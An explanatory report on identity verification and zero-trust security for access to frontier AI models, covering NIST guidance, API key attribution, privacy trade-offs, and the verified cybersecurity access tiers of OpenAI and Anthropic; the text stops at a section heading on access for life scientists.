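# Identity Verification Before Access to Frontier AI Models: What Zero-Trust Security Offers and What It Costs in Privacy

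## What does it mean to verify identity before an AI model answers?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, run most of them on servers they control, and sell access over the internet. Such a company is called a provider. A customer's software sends a prompt to a network address, called the inference endpoint, and receives the model's output from the same address.

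AI providers don't meet their customers, and they have begun to ask for proof of identity. In April 2025, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, OpenAI introduced a check for organizations that use its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Someone from the organization had to present a government-issued ID from a supported country. Anthropic now asks some users for a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and sometimes for a live selfie, according to its page *Identity verification on Claude*.

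Verifying identity before a model answers follows the reasoning of zero trust, a doctrine familiar from corporate security that the US standards agency NIST set out in SP 800-207. Under zero trust, a system evaluates the sender before granting access, rather than trusting a request because of where it comes from. "Verifying identity" can mean several different acts, and an ordinary request to a model involves most of them without anyone checking a passport.

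### One request, from program to model and back

Suppose Ana Ruiz, a biologist who writes software for a small laboratory, wants her program to summarize research papers with Anthropic's model Claude. She first needs an account in the company's web console and, usually, an API key, a long secret string that the console generates (Anthropic, *API overview*). An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the name, email address, phone number and payment information that the company collects when someone signs up and pays. At this stage the provider has the details Ruiz typed into a form. A working card and a reachable phone are some evidence that those details are accurate, but nobody has compared her face with an identity document.

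Her program then sends its request. The headers, which are lines of technical information before the content, contain the key, the API version, the data format, and sometimes the ID of a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. The body contains the model's name, a limit on the answer's length, and the prompt. No standard field gives the sender's legal name, profession or reason for asking. The provider can also estimate a location from the IP address that sent the request. If Ruiz runs her program on a rented server, that location is the data center's, and she may be on another continent.

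The endpoint runs several separate checks before the model produces anything, as the error codes show. In Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, code 401 means there is a problem with the key, such as expiry, 402 means there is a billing problem, and 403 means a valid key lacks permission for the request. OpenAI returns 401 for a wrong key, and also for a correct key sent from an IP address outside the customer's approved list. It returns 403 for a request from an unsupported country and 429 for an account without credit.

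The key identifies an account, but only the prompt gives the provider much information about what the sender wants. The sender may word the prompt to hide their purpose.

The answer also comes back with identifiers. Anthropic's response headers include a unique request ID and the ID of the organization that the API key belongs to, and OpenAI's *API Overview* describes equivalents. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs may contain the prompt, the response and the results of automated classifiers. OpenAI classes account details, billing information and usage statistics separately, as "system data". Some customers get OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and outputs out of the logs, but OpenAI still has a record of the account that made the request.

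So far Ruiz has been both the account holder and the author of the prompt, but these are often different people. If she turns her program into a public website, she should send her visitors' prompts through her own server, as Anthropic's *Authentication* advises, because anyone who opens a webpage can read a key in its code. Every visitor's question then reaches Anthropic under Ruiz's key and from her server's address, which makes her an intermediary. Large cloud platforms are intermediaries on a larger scale. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, authenticates to Amazon's identity system.

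Anthropic also offers a way to verify iPhone and Mac apps that call its API directly, by checking that each installation is a genuine, unmodified copy of a registered app. This check gives Anthropic no information about the person using the device.

### Proofing, authentication, authorization and attribution

Four terms distinguish these acts, and NIST's *Glossary* defines the first three. Identity proofing means collecting, validating and verifying information about someone to gain assurance that a claimed identity is real, and it usually happens once. Authentication means the sender proves control of a credential, such as a key, that already belongs to an account, and it happens repeatedly. Authorization is the decision to grant access, which a system typically makes by evaluating the sender's attributes. Attribution comes afterwards and links a request to an account or a person.

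Now suppose Ruiz has passed an identity check with her own passport, and a colleague then pastes her key into a public code repository. A stranger finds the key and uses it to send a request. Authentication succeeds because the key is valid, and authorization succeeds because Ruiz's account has permission to use the model. The log attributes the request to Ruiz, who knows nothing about it. The identity check was sound, but it has made matters worse for her in one respect, because the mistaken record now carries a verified name.

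Small changes to the story break a different link each time.

| What happens | Proofing | Authentication | Authorization | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz uses her own key | Sound | Succeeds | Succeeds | Correct |
| A thief uses her key | Sound | Succeeds | Succeeds | Leads to the wrong person |
| Ruiz uses an expired key | Sound | Fails | Never reached | No output to attribute |
| Ruiz asks for a model that her account may not use | Sound | Succeeds | Fails | Correct, for a refused request |
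| An impostor opens an account with forged papers | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Right account, wrong name |
| A customer never shows an ID and uses an ordinary model | None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Reaches an account, perhaps no further |

The theft works because an API key is a bearer credential, meaning that whoever presents it is treated as its owner. With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key that never leaves their possession, and the recipient checks the result with a matching public key. NIST says signatures support non-repudiation, which is protection against someone falsely denying a transaction. A bearer key offers no comparable support because the secret itself is sent with every request and any copy works as well as the original. If Ruiz denies sending the stranger's prompt, the key in the log isn't enough to determine who sent it.

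Providers can reduce the risk that someone else will use a customer's key. Anthropic lets customers choose how long a key lasts, from three hours to no expiry, and restrict the addresses from which it works. A customer can also replace the permanent key with tokens that expire quickly, which a program obtains by proving its identity to a system the customer already trusts. Anthropic warns that this arrangement is only as secure as that system's configuration. When OpenAI's check was new, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals get into a machine that is logging in and hijack the credential.

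Some keys are designed not to identify a person. Anthropic's personal keys act as a named user, while its service account keys act as an identity that an organization creates for a program. An older type, the workspace key, acts as "no one" and keeps working after the employee who created it leaves. A log can then identify the customer company but not the employee or program responsible.

Authorization is also distinct from proofing. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that verification is "one part of access eligibility" and that some models or features require a further review or approval. Ruiz may prove her identity and still be denied the model or feature she wants.

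### Anonymous, pseudonymous and identified use

There is a wide middle ground between a verified name and no name at all. Use of a model is anonymous toward the provider when the provider cannot name the sender or link the request to the sender's other requests. The second condition, called unlinkability, is harder to meet. Use is pseudonymous when requests carry a persistent label that has no public tie to a legal identity. NIST describes a pseudonymous identifier as "meaningless but unique", meaning that it reveals nothing about the person but lets a service associate many interactions with one individual. Use is identified when the provider knows which real person or organization is behind the account.

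By these definitions, an ordinary API key rules out anonymity for the account holder, because each request is linked to the same organization. A developer can still be pseudonymous by signing up under an invented name, but a payment card will usually link the account to their real one.

A person can also be pseudonymous to one party and identifiable to another. Ruiz might publish her results under a pen name while Anthropic can, when it needs to, look up her verification record at Persona, the outside company that collects and holds the ID images. Ruiz may know her website's visitors well, but Anthropic cannot tell them apart unless she attaches an end-user identifier, a stable label for each visitor. Whoever keeps the table that connects labels to names can identify the people behind the labels. Under the earlier version of its privacy policy, for example, Anthropic separated flagged conversations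 from user IDs before training its safety classifiers on them, but reserved the right to re-identify the material to act against the user responsible.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow an organization to use anonymous or pseudonymous accounts when a service does not require confidence in a person's real-life identity. It therefore makes sense for a provider to decide what it needs to know, and why, before choosing which document to ask for.

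### Four purposes and the facts they require

Providers describe their reasons broadly. Anthropic writes that verification helps it "prevent abuse, enforce our usage policies, and comply with legal obligations". OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* cites compliance, security and the need to confirm that users are eligible. When OpenAI introduced the check for organizations, it said the purpose was to mitigate unsafe use, but it did not answer IT Brew's question about which threats it had in mind. Four more specific purposes fit these descriptions, and they require providers to establish different facts.

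Identity verification can deter dangerous use, since someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack may hesitate if the provider could give the police a name. This requires accountability, meaning that the provider or a court could reach a real person or organization, whatever their nationality. A provider that wants to allow some customers what it refuses to others also needs to know their profession and whether they have permission to do the work, because a security tester and a criminal hacker may send the same prompt. Passports don't show either fact, so some providers use verified access tiers, which are levels of access open only to vetted users.

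**Enforcing bans.** A ban has little effect if the banned person can return the next day with a new email address. To enforce it, the provider needs uniqueness, which means assurance that a new applicant is not someone it has already banned. OpenAI's original rule let each ID verify one organization every 90 days, and the company now limits each individual to a single account or organization. In principle, a provider could ensure uniqueness without knowing anyone's name, as long as it could reliably limit each person to one account.

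A provider may verify identity to stop competitors from copying its model's answers in bulk to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Bloomberg reported in January 2025, in an account that IT Brew repeats, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Each prompt in such a campaign may look harmless, so the provider needs to detect when one party controls many accounts. Checking that each account holder is a different, real and reachable person is not enough, because a company with fifty employees can present fifty genuine passports. The provider also has to learn whom the account holders work for.

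A provider may verify identity to obey sanctions and export rules. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API, and may suspend an account that uses the service, or offers it to others, anywhere else. Depending on the rule, what matters may be a customer's present location, residence or nationality, or who owns a company. An IP address is weak evidence of present location and no evidence of the others. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* offered an outside guess that OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers from particular countries and to tie each developer to one client organization. One ID check serves these two separate aims.

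A government ID therefore helps a good deal with accountability and uniqueness, often indicates nationality, and is useless for establishing a profession. It also discloses more than any one purpose requires. NIST's *Glossary* describes a narrower alternative, the "derived attribute value", which is a limited statement such as "older than 18" given in place of a date of birth. Similar statements, such as "holds no other account", could work for AI access. At present neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts mobile driver's licenses or other digital IDs for these checks, and customers photograph the whole document.

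Verifying identity is also harder when customers query a model than when they train one. Earlier proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules in AI, modelled on banks' practice of identifying customers and assessing their risk, concerned companies that rent computing power to train models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that those customers are large, identifiable and committed to long-running jobs, whereas an inference endpoint receives a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by software. Monitoring those requests also raises privacy concerns that monitoring a training run does not, because each may contain something a person wrote. Providers already use authenticated accounts and traceable requests, which Ansari considers short of full KYC. NIST's identity guidelines do not explicitly address access to APIs on behalf of other people, which is the situation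 of the visitors to Ruiz's website.

Zero trust is easier for an employer to adopt than for an AI provider. An employer hired the people who send the requests, and it can issue their laptops, define their duties and dismiss them. A provider deals with strangers in many countries, some of them hidden behind other companies' software and some with good reasons for withholding their names. It is therefore unclear whether a method built for a company's own staff suits a service open to the public.

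## What does zero-trust architecture require?

Before zero trust, an organization typically put its main defenses at the boundary between its own network and the internet, where a firewall filtered traffic. Employees who logged in from inside could reach many systems, and so could an intruder who had stolen one password or infected one machine. Security engineers call an intruder's spread from system to system lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020; NIST SP 800-207) lists it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. The boundary has also become hard to find, because staff work from home on their own laptops and much of an organization's data sits on rented cloud servers.

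### From the perimeter to zero trust

John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester, popularized the term "zero trust." In *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), he cited an old saying that a network should be like an M&M, with a crunchy outside and a soft center, and argued that the soft center was the problem. One example was Philip Cummings, who worked until 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords, and a crime syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report. He set up a laptop that let his partners keep downloading reports for two years after he left. The US government estimated that they stole about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses. The bureaus never noticed the scheme, and a customer, Ford's credit company, discovered it.

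Kindervag proposed that organizations secure access to every resource regardless of location, give users only the access they need, and inspect and log all traffic. Kindervag also warned that identity is "ultimately unknowable" in computer systems. An outsider can read network addresses from traffic and can force someone to reveal a password. Even if the network's owner identifies a sender correctly, the owner can't tell from that what the sender intends to do.

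The idea is older than Kindervag's report. Rose and colleagues trace it to a US Defense Department strategy called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicized the case against relying on network location. Google built its own version, BeyondCorp, to let employees work from any network without a virtual private network. Access depended on the user and the device. Security vendors then stretched the term "zero trust." According to Virtualization Review's *After Vendor Hype, Forrester Publishes Its Own Definition of 'Zero Trust'* (2022), Forrester published its own definition to reclaim the term.

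Rose and colleagues write that zero trust aims to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organization treats as compromised. Least privilege means giving each user only the access a task needs. They compare the older model to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move freely around the boarding area, all equally trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, so that the trusted area behind it is small.

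### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets. They call them an ideal goal and accept that an organization may not fully implement them all.

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. An organization may also count employees' own phones if these can reach its systems.
2. The organization secures all communication, wherever it comes from. A request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.
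3. The organization grants access to individual resources for one session at a time, with the least privilege that the task needs. Permission to open the staff calendar does not carry over to the payroll database.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It can take account of the user's role, the device's software, the time and location of the request, past behavior and reports of current attacks. The rules can be stricter for more sensitive data.
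5. The organization monitors the security of all the devices it owns or allows to connect. It may refuse a laptop with known vulnerabilities, or let a personal phone reach some resources but not others.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the organization keeps re-evaluating trust while the session lasts. It should use multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a physical key, for at least some resources.
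7. The organization collects as much information as possible about its devices, its network and the requests it receives, and uses that information to improve its security.

Verifying a user's identity meets only some of the requirements on this list. An employer that checked every employee's passport but not the security of their laptops would not be practicing zero trust.

### Sessions and requests

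Rose and colleagues describe zero trust less strictly than the common summary, "authenticate every request", and they are not entirely consistent. Their definition concerns per-request decisions, and their introduction mentions continually authenticating and authorizing each access request. Their third tenet, however, grants access per session and allows the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently", rather than directly before a transaction. Under the sixth, the organization's policy determines when a user must authenticate again. It may require this after a set time, or when the user requests a new resource, tries to change one, or behaves unusually. In setting the policy, the organization weighs security against availability, usability and cost.

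They do rule out treating one successful login as proof that every later request is equally valid.

Later NIST guidance separates authentication from authorization more clearly. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, deal with software made of many small services that call one another over a network. They want a separate access decision for every request, but concede that making services authenticate each time would slow the application too much. Services therefore authenticate when they open a connection, which expires soon afterwards, in some configurations after 15 to 30 minutes. Users log in and receive short-lived credentials, which the system exchanges for a token that each service checks as the request passes through. The system must still confirm, for each request, that the user is allowed to perform the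 requested action.

More precisely, under zero trust, permission can be reconsidered at every request, while users and services prove their identity again only at intervals. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide for organizations building zero-trust systems, describes the same sequence. The organization checks the context of a request, opens a secure session if the request meets its policy, and continues to assess the risk during the session.

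### How the system makes a decision

In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to grant access, and a policy enforcement point lets the traffic through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out. The administrator creates any credential the session needs and instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

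The enforcement point sits between the user and the resource. It may be a software agent on the user's laptop paired with a gateway in front of the resource, or a single web portal. Nobody should be able to reach the resource by another route. The components exchange instructions on a separate channel, the control plane, which ordinary devices cannot access directly. The organization's work traffic travels on the data plane.

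The engine decides using what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm, which combines five kinds of input. Suppose a payroll clerk working from home tries to open a colleague's payroll record on a company laptop that has missed two security updates.

| Input | What it contains | In Osei's case |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource wanted and the software making the request | An approved payroll program asks for one record |
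| Subject database | Accounts, roles, privileges and sometimes past behavior | Osei is a payroll clerk, has logged in with two factors, and is behaving as usual |
| Asset database | The recorded state of each device, for comparison with its observed state | The laptop belongs to the company but lacks two updates |
| Resource requirements | The minimum conditions for using this resource | Payroll requires two-factor login and sets a higher bar for changing a record than for reading it |
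| Threat intelligence | Reports of current attacks, malware and software flaws | There are no reports of attacks on the flaws that the updates fix |

The agent on the laptop sends Osei's request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the engine. The engine's decision depends on the kind of algorithm his employer has chosen. Under a criteria-based algorithm, he must meet every condition. If one condition is that the laptop be up to date, the engine denies his request because his laptop is not, even though he is who he claims to be and needs the record for his job.

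A score-based algorithm weighs the inputs against one another. Rose and colleagues give no numbers, but suppose the employer awards up to 40 points for the login, 30 for the device, 20 for behavior and 10 for location. Reading a record takes more than 70 points, and changing one takes more than 90. Osei earns full marks except for the device, which gets 10. His total is 80, so he can read the record but can't change the bank account on it. If a threat report then shows that criminals are exploiting one of the unpatched flaws, the device's score drops to zero. His total falls to 70, and he can no longer read the record. Once he installs the updates, he has 100 points and can do both.

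When the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up a channel that carries encrypted data between the laptop's agent and the database's gateway. The channel closes when Osei finishes, when the session times out, or when he fails to reauthenticate when asked.

The algorithm may also use his recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. A contextual algorithm, which uses past requests, may raise an alert if the number suddenly passes 100. A singular algorithm, which evaluates each request alone, could approve all of them because each is within the employee's role. Rose and colleagues prefer the contextual kind, although it requires the organization to keep a record of each person's activity. They also expect the system to refuse some people it should admit until administrators have tuned it.

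### Threats that remain

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has a human resources employee's password and company laptop may still be able to open the employee database. A dishonest employee may be able to do the same. The architecture limits the damage by keeping the attacker out of systems that the account has no permission to use, and a contextual algorithm may detect an unusual pattern. Neither measure helps much if the attacker wants only what the account is allowed to see and takes it slowly. Rose and colleagues also expect criminals to respond to multifactor authentication by trying to trick people into giving up the second factor.

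Anyone who can edit the policy engine's rules can, deliberately or by mistake, admit people who should stay out. A compromised policy administrator could also open connections that the rules forbid. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every configuration change. Because no connection can open without the policy engine and policy administrator, an attack or a cloud failure that takes them offline can also stop the organization's work.

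Software that manages security on an organization's behalf may need only an API key for tasks that would require a human administrator to pass multifactor authentication. An attacker could steal the software's credentials, or trick it into doing something the attacker has no permission to do. How such software should authenticate was an open issue when Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020.

The records used to make contextual decisions are also valuable to attackers. Stored traffic can help an intruder work out how the network is built, and the access policies indicate which accounts are most worth stealing. Rose and colleagues advise organizations to protect this material with their most restrictive rules.

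Rose and colleagues discuss privacy only briefly. They treat inspecting and logging traffic as a core requirement of zero trust. Where an organization cannot decrypt the traffic, they say it should at least log metadata, such as the source and destination. They recognize that traffic may contain private information and that the system may use biometric data to evaluate requests. They suggest informing users, obtaining consent through a login page or banner, and educating staff, and they refer readers to NIST's separate Privacy Framework for a fuller process. They do not limit how long an organization may keep the logs or ask it to separate names from activity, and in their seventh tenet they call for collecting as much information as possible. An employee who needs the system to do a job also cannot easily decline a consent banner. In the studies of multifactor authentication that they cite,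 some users felt that their employers were constantly monitoring them for violations.

### Levels of confidence in an identity

Zero trust depends on knowing who the users are, but SP 800-207 leaves the details of how to identify them to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63. The current edition, SP 800-63-4, rates identity proofing and authentication separately, with three identity assurance levels (IALs) for proofing and three authentication assurance levels (AALs) for authentication.

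| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service checks the applicant's core details against credible sources and takes steps to link them to the applicant | One factor, such as a password, is enough |
| 2 | The service collects more evidence and checks it more rigorously | The user must present two different factors |
| 3 | A trained agent deals with the applicant in person and collects at least one biometric | The user proves possession of a private key that cannot leave its device, and also uses a password or something that unlocks the key |

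A third scale, the federation assurance level (FAL), applies when one organization relies on another to confirm who a user is, for example when an employee logs in to a partner company's system with a work account. It rates how robustly the organization that confirms the user's identity passes on the login result and any details about the user.

NIST wants organizations to choose assurance levels according to the harm a failure could cause. For each group of users, organizations rate the impact as low, moderate or high, considering harms such as financial loss, unauthorized access to information and danger to human safety. The assessment concerns an intruder who gets in because the identity system has failed. High assurance therefore protects against impostors but does not address a correctly identified user who intends to do harm, which was the risk Cummings posed while he still worked on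 the help desk.

NIST permits pseudonymous accounts, but an account under an unchecked, invented name falls below the scale because even IAL1 now requires some proofing. A service may need only some of the three functions, so it could leave out proofing and still require strong authentication. It would then have good evidence that the same key holder had returned, without knowing that person's name. NIST also lets organizations split a service so that its less sensitive parts require less assurance. A user might then remain pseudonymous for most purposes and go through proofing only for the parts that require it.

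### What the organization must already control

SP 800-207 does not require the organization to own the network. It assumes that employees, contractors and visitors will bring their own devices, and that some of the organization's resources may run on another company's cloud.

They do assume that the resource is the organization's to protect. The organization decides who needs access, writes the rules, and can place an enforcement point in front of the resource so that every request must pass through it. It can also monitor traffic on its network, although encryption may hide the contents.

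The organization must also enroll its users beforehand. The policy engine needs a record of each person or program that may make a request, including its role and privileges. An employer can draw this information from its staff records. Rose and colleagues advise organizations to survey their users, devices and business processes before they begin. If that knowledge is incomplete, the engine's most common error will be refusing legitimate requests.

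The assumption about devices is more demanding. The organization must use credentials it has issued to distinguish the devices it owns or manages from all others, and it must know their current state. Osei's employer could act on the missing updates because its software was running on his laptop. When a personal device connects through a web portal, an organization can examine it only during the connection, and may learn little about it even then.

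Because of these assumptions, Rose and colleagues apply the tenets only to work within an organization or with its partners. They exclude "anonymous public or consumer-facing business processes" because an organization cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. They make a partial exception for registered customers, a category that includes an AI provider's account holders. A company can set rules for these customers' passwords, offer or require multifactor authentication, and look for signs of automated attack, such as a sudden rise in requests from unfamiliar browsers. But it usually does not own their devices, and the law may restrict what it can record about them.

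## Who must prove their identity to use a frontier model today?

For most purposes, OpenAI and Anthropic still let customers register with an email address and a payment method. They ask some ordinary account holders for an identity document, and they vet everyone who applies for a verified access tier, where customers get fewer refusals on subjects such as hacking and biology. Both companies changed their rules several times during 2026, sometimes only weeks apart.

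### Checks on ordinary accounts

When OpenAI introduced organization verification in April 2025, it blamed a small minority of developers who broke its usage policies. Singh (2025), in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reported that the company accepted documents from more than 200 countries but warned that some organizations would not be eligible. Unverified organizations could keep using existing models, and OpenAI suggested that the newer ones might open to everyone later.

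According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers who had not verified their identity could not use the new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini if they were in usage tiers 1 to 3, which depend largely on past spending. Unverified customers in tiers 4 and 5 could use them, but without summaries of the models' reasoning. No unverified customer could use the image model gpt-image-1.

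By October 22, 2026, OpenAI had split verification into two checks, one for businesses and one for personal identity. Business verification establishes that an organization exists and that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may compare the name, address and registration number the applicant supplies with official records. Identity verification checks a person and requires a physical ID with a full name, date of birth and photo. Some products require both checks, while advertisers need only business verification. Approval for one product or workspace does not necessarily carry over to another.

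Anthropic began asking selected customers for ID in April 2026. It may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, but also during "routine platform integrity checks". Customers may find these requests hard to predict because they can be asked for ID without having requested anything new.

| | OpenAI, October 22, 2026 | Anthropic, August 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company asks | Before a customer uses certain products, features, models or programs | When a customer seeks certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons |
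| Documents it accepts | Passport, driver's license, state, provincial or national ID card, residence permit, employment authorization card | Physical government photo ID from most countries, such as a passport, driver's license or national ID card |
| Documents it rejects | Expired IDs, copies and scans, digital IDs, student cards, temporary paper IDs | The same |
| Selfie | On request | On request, taken live with a phone |
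| If the check fails | No manual override and no details of the decision; a retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers one | Several attempts, then a help form |

A customer who fails OpenAI's check keeps the access they already had. Anthropic does not promise this on its verification page, and it directs people whose accounts it banned after verification to an appeal form.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used Persona to examine identity documents. In April 2025, developers reported that OpenAI had sent them to Persona's site, and an applicant for OpenAI's cybersecurity tier reported the same in August 2026. Anthropic calls itself the "data controller" for its checks. It decides how Persona may use the images and how long Persona keeps them.

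Other large developers have asked for less. In 2025 a Google account was enough to get a key for the Gemini API, and xAI sold access to its Grok models to customers with an account and a means of payment. Meta let people download its Llama models after they filled in a form with their legal name, date of birth and organization, but it did not ask for an identity document. All three may have tightened their rules since. A stricter rule at Meta would do little about the copies people already have, because they can run them on their own computers without sending Meta any requests.

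### Fewer refusals for verified defenders

Cybersecurity has the most developed access tiers, because defenders often need the same help as attackers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 7, 2026) compares responses at different levels of access. In one example, a user asks for working code that exploits a published vulnerability in a common web framework. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner that finds affected versions. For a member of the Trusted Access for Cyber program, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but still refuses to attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure, builds the attack and compromises a test service.

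OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. The main benefit for members was therefore fewer refusals rather than extra ability. The same is true of Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as it stood on November 25, 2026, describes it and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. On one test of scientific work, Mythos scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

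In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations under Project Glasswing, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). On June 2 it added 150 more, bringing the total to about 200, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. A week later it announced a public version, Fable 5, which passed some risky requests to a weaker model. In October it opened applications for Mythos 5.1 through its Cyber Verification Program.

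Anthropic explained its caution in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, writing that a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to avoid blocking defenders, and that to its knowledge no developer had built them. Checking the customer provides some of the information that a filter cannot get from the prompt. OpenAI gave a similar reason in May, writing that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized; an ID can help only with the first.

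OpenAI has since renamed its program Daybreak and divided it into levels. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of November 30, 2026, and those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as of December 2.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Standard | No application needed | Ordinary safeguards and no access to the specialized Cyber models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
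| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations, with separate approval | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | The same models for authorized attacks and exploit development |
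| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | The same models for authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An independent researcher can therefore enter only the lowest vetted tier at either company, although OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception. Anthropic's lowest tier offers more than OpenAI's. A researcher with Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but with the same safeguards as a customer who never applied, while a researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2. In late November, Anthropic's page about Mythos 5.2 still described access as limited to "vetted organizations", but the program's rules include individuals on paid plans.

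On Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, access turns on automatically after approval. On its Enterprise plan and API, an administrator must first choose which staff or projects may use the tier. OpenAI leaves the same choice to an organization's administrator, and the user or program must also enable Daybreak for the request. Neither company lets verified customers pass their access on to others at will. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products. Anthropic approves some outside services individually, such as those in which a security firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished report.

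### Passkeys and hardware keys

Anyone who steals a verified account gets its privileges, so both companies have tied their cyber tiers to stronger logins. OpenAI's rule relies on passkeys. A passkey is a private key, stored on a phone, computer or separate device, that signs a challenge from the genuine website. A fake login page cannot collect a passkey the way it can collect a typed password.

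From June 1, 2026, OpenAI required individuals who used its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. Organizations could instead attest that their login systems resisted phishing. OpenAI then required a hardware-backed passkey. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that members without one by September 1 would revert to default access. OpenAI still gave that deadline on August 20 but later moved it to October 1.

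By November 28, 2026, OpenAI required individual Daybreak members to have a paid plan and at least one physical security key certified under FIDO2, an industry standard for passkeys. The key must keep its passkey on the device and send OpenAI signed information about its model when the member registers it. Members also need a second login method, which can be a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager.

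The stricter login makes it easier for members to lock themselves out. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* (version of October 31, 2026) explains that the setting disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message. A member who loses every login method must enter a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account permanently, because support staff cannot reset it. A member who turns the setting off can lose Daybreak approval and must then verify their identity again to regain it.

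Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* described a problem for customers who run automated software. If every API call needed a hardware key, a person would have to be present each time, but if one login covers many calls, a thief who steals the session can avoid the key. Forrester also warned that the keys cost money to ship and replace, can be awkward for people with limited dexterity or vision, and may be unavailable in some countries. It preferred software passkeys tied to one device, combined with continuous checks on the user's behavior and circumstances.

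The automation problem is less serious for organizations, because OpenAI brings them into Daybreak through a separate process. An independent researcher who can't buy or use a hardware key has no such alternative.

Anthropic is tightening its rules more gradually. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires some form of multifactor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, logins must resist phishing, and programs must use short-lived credentials instead of API keys. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant logins.

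### Evidence beyond an ID

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government ID, takes a selfie if asked, and describes their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, it wants a record it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A testing firm can cite a recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams. A firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A new firm with good staff could therefore have to wait a year.

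Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks and that their staff work on devices the organization controls. These attestations are the applicant's own word, but Anthropic can enforce other requirements directly. For example, it keeps a workspace inactive until its API-key settings comply. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth with the US government.

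An organization can prove all of this and still be refused. In the October 2026 version of its rules, Anthropic listed as factors the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI's factors include an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and the company says that no contract or purchase guarantees approval.

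These criteria leave the companies a good deal of discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access was creating a new center of power, because security firms now compete partly on which models they can use. Anthropic's October expansion widened access considerably, but Anthropic still decides who gets it.

### Access for life scientists

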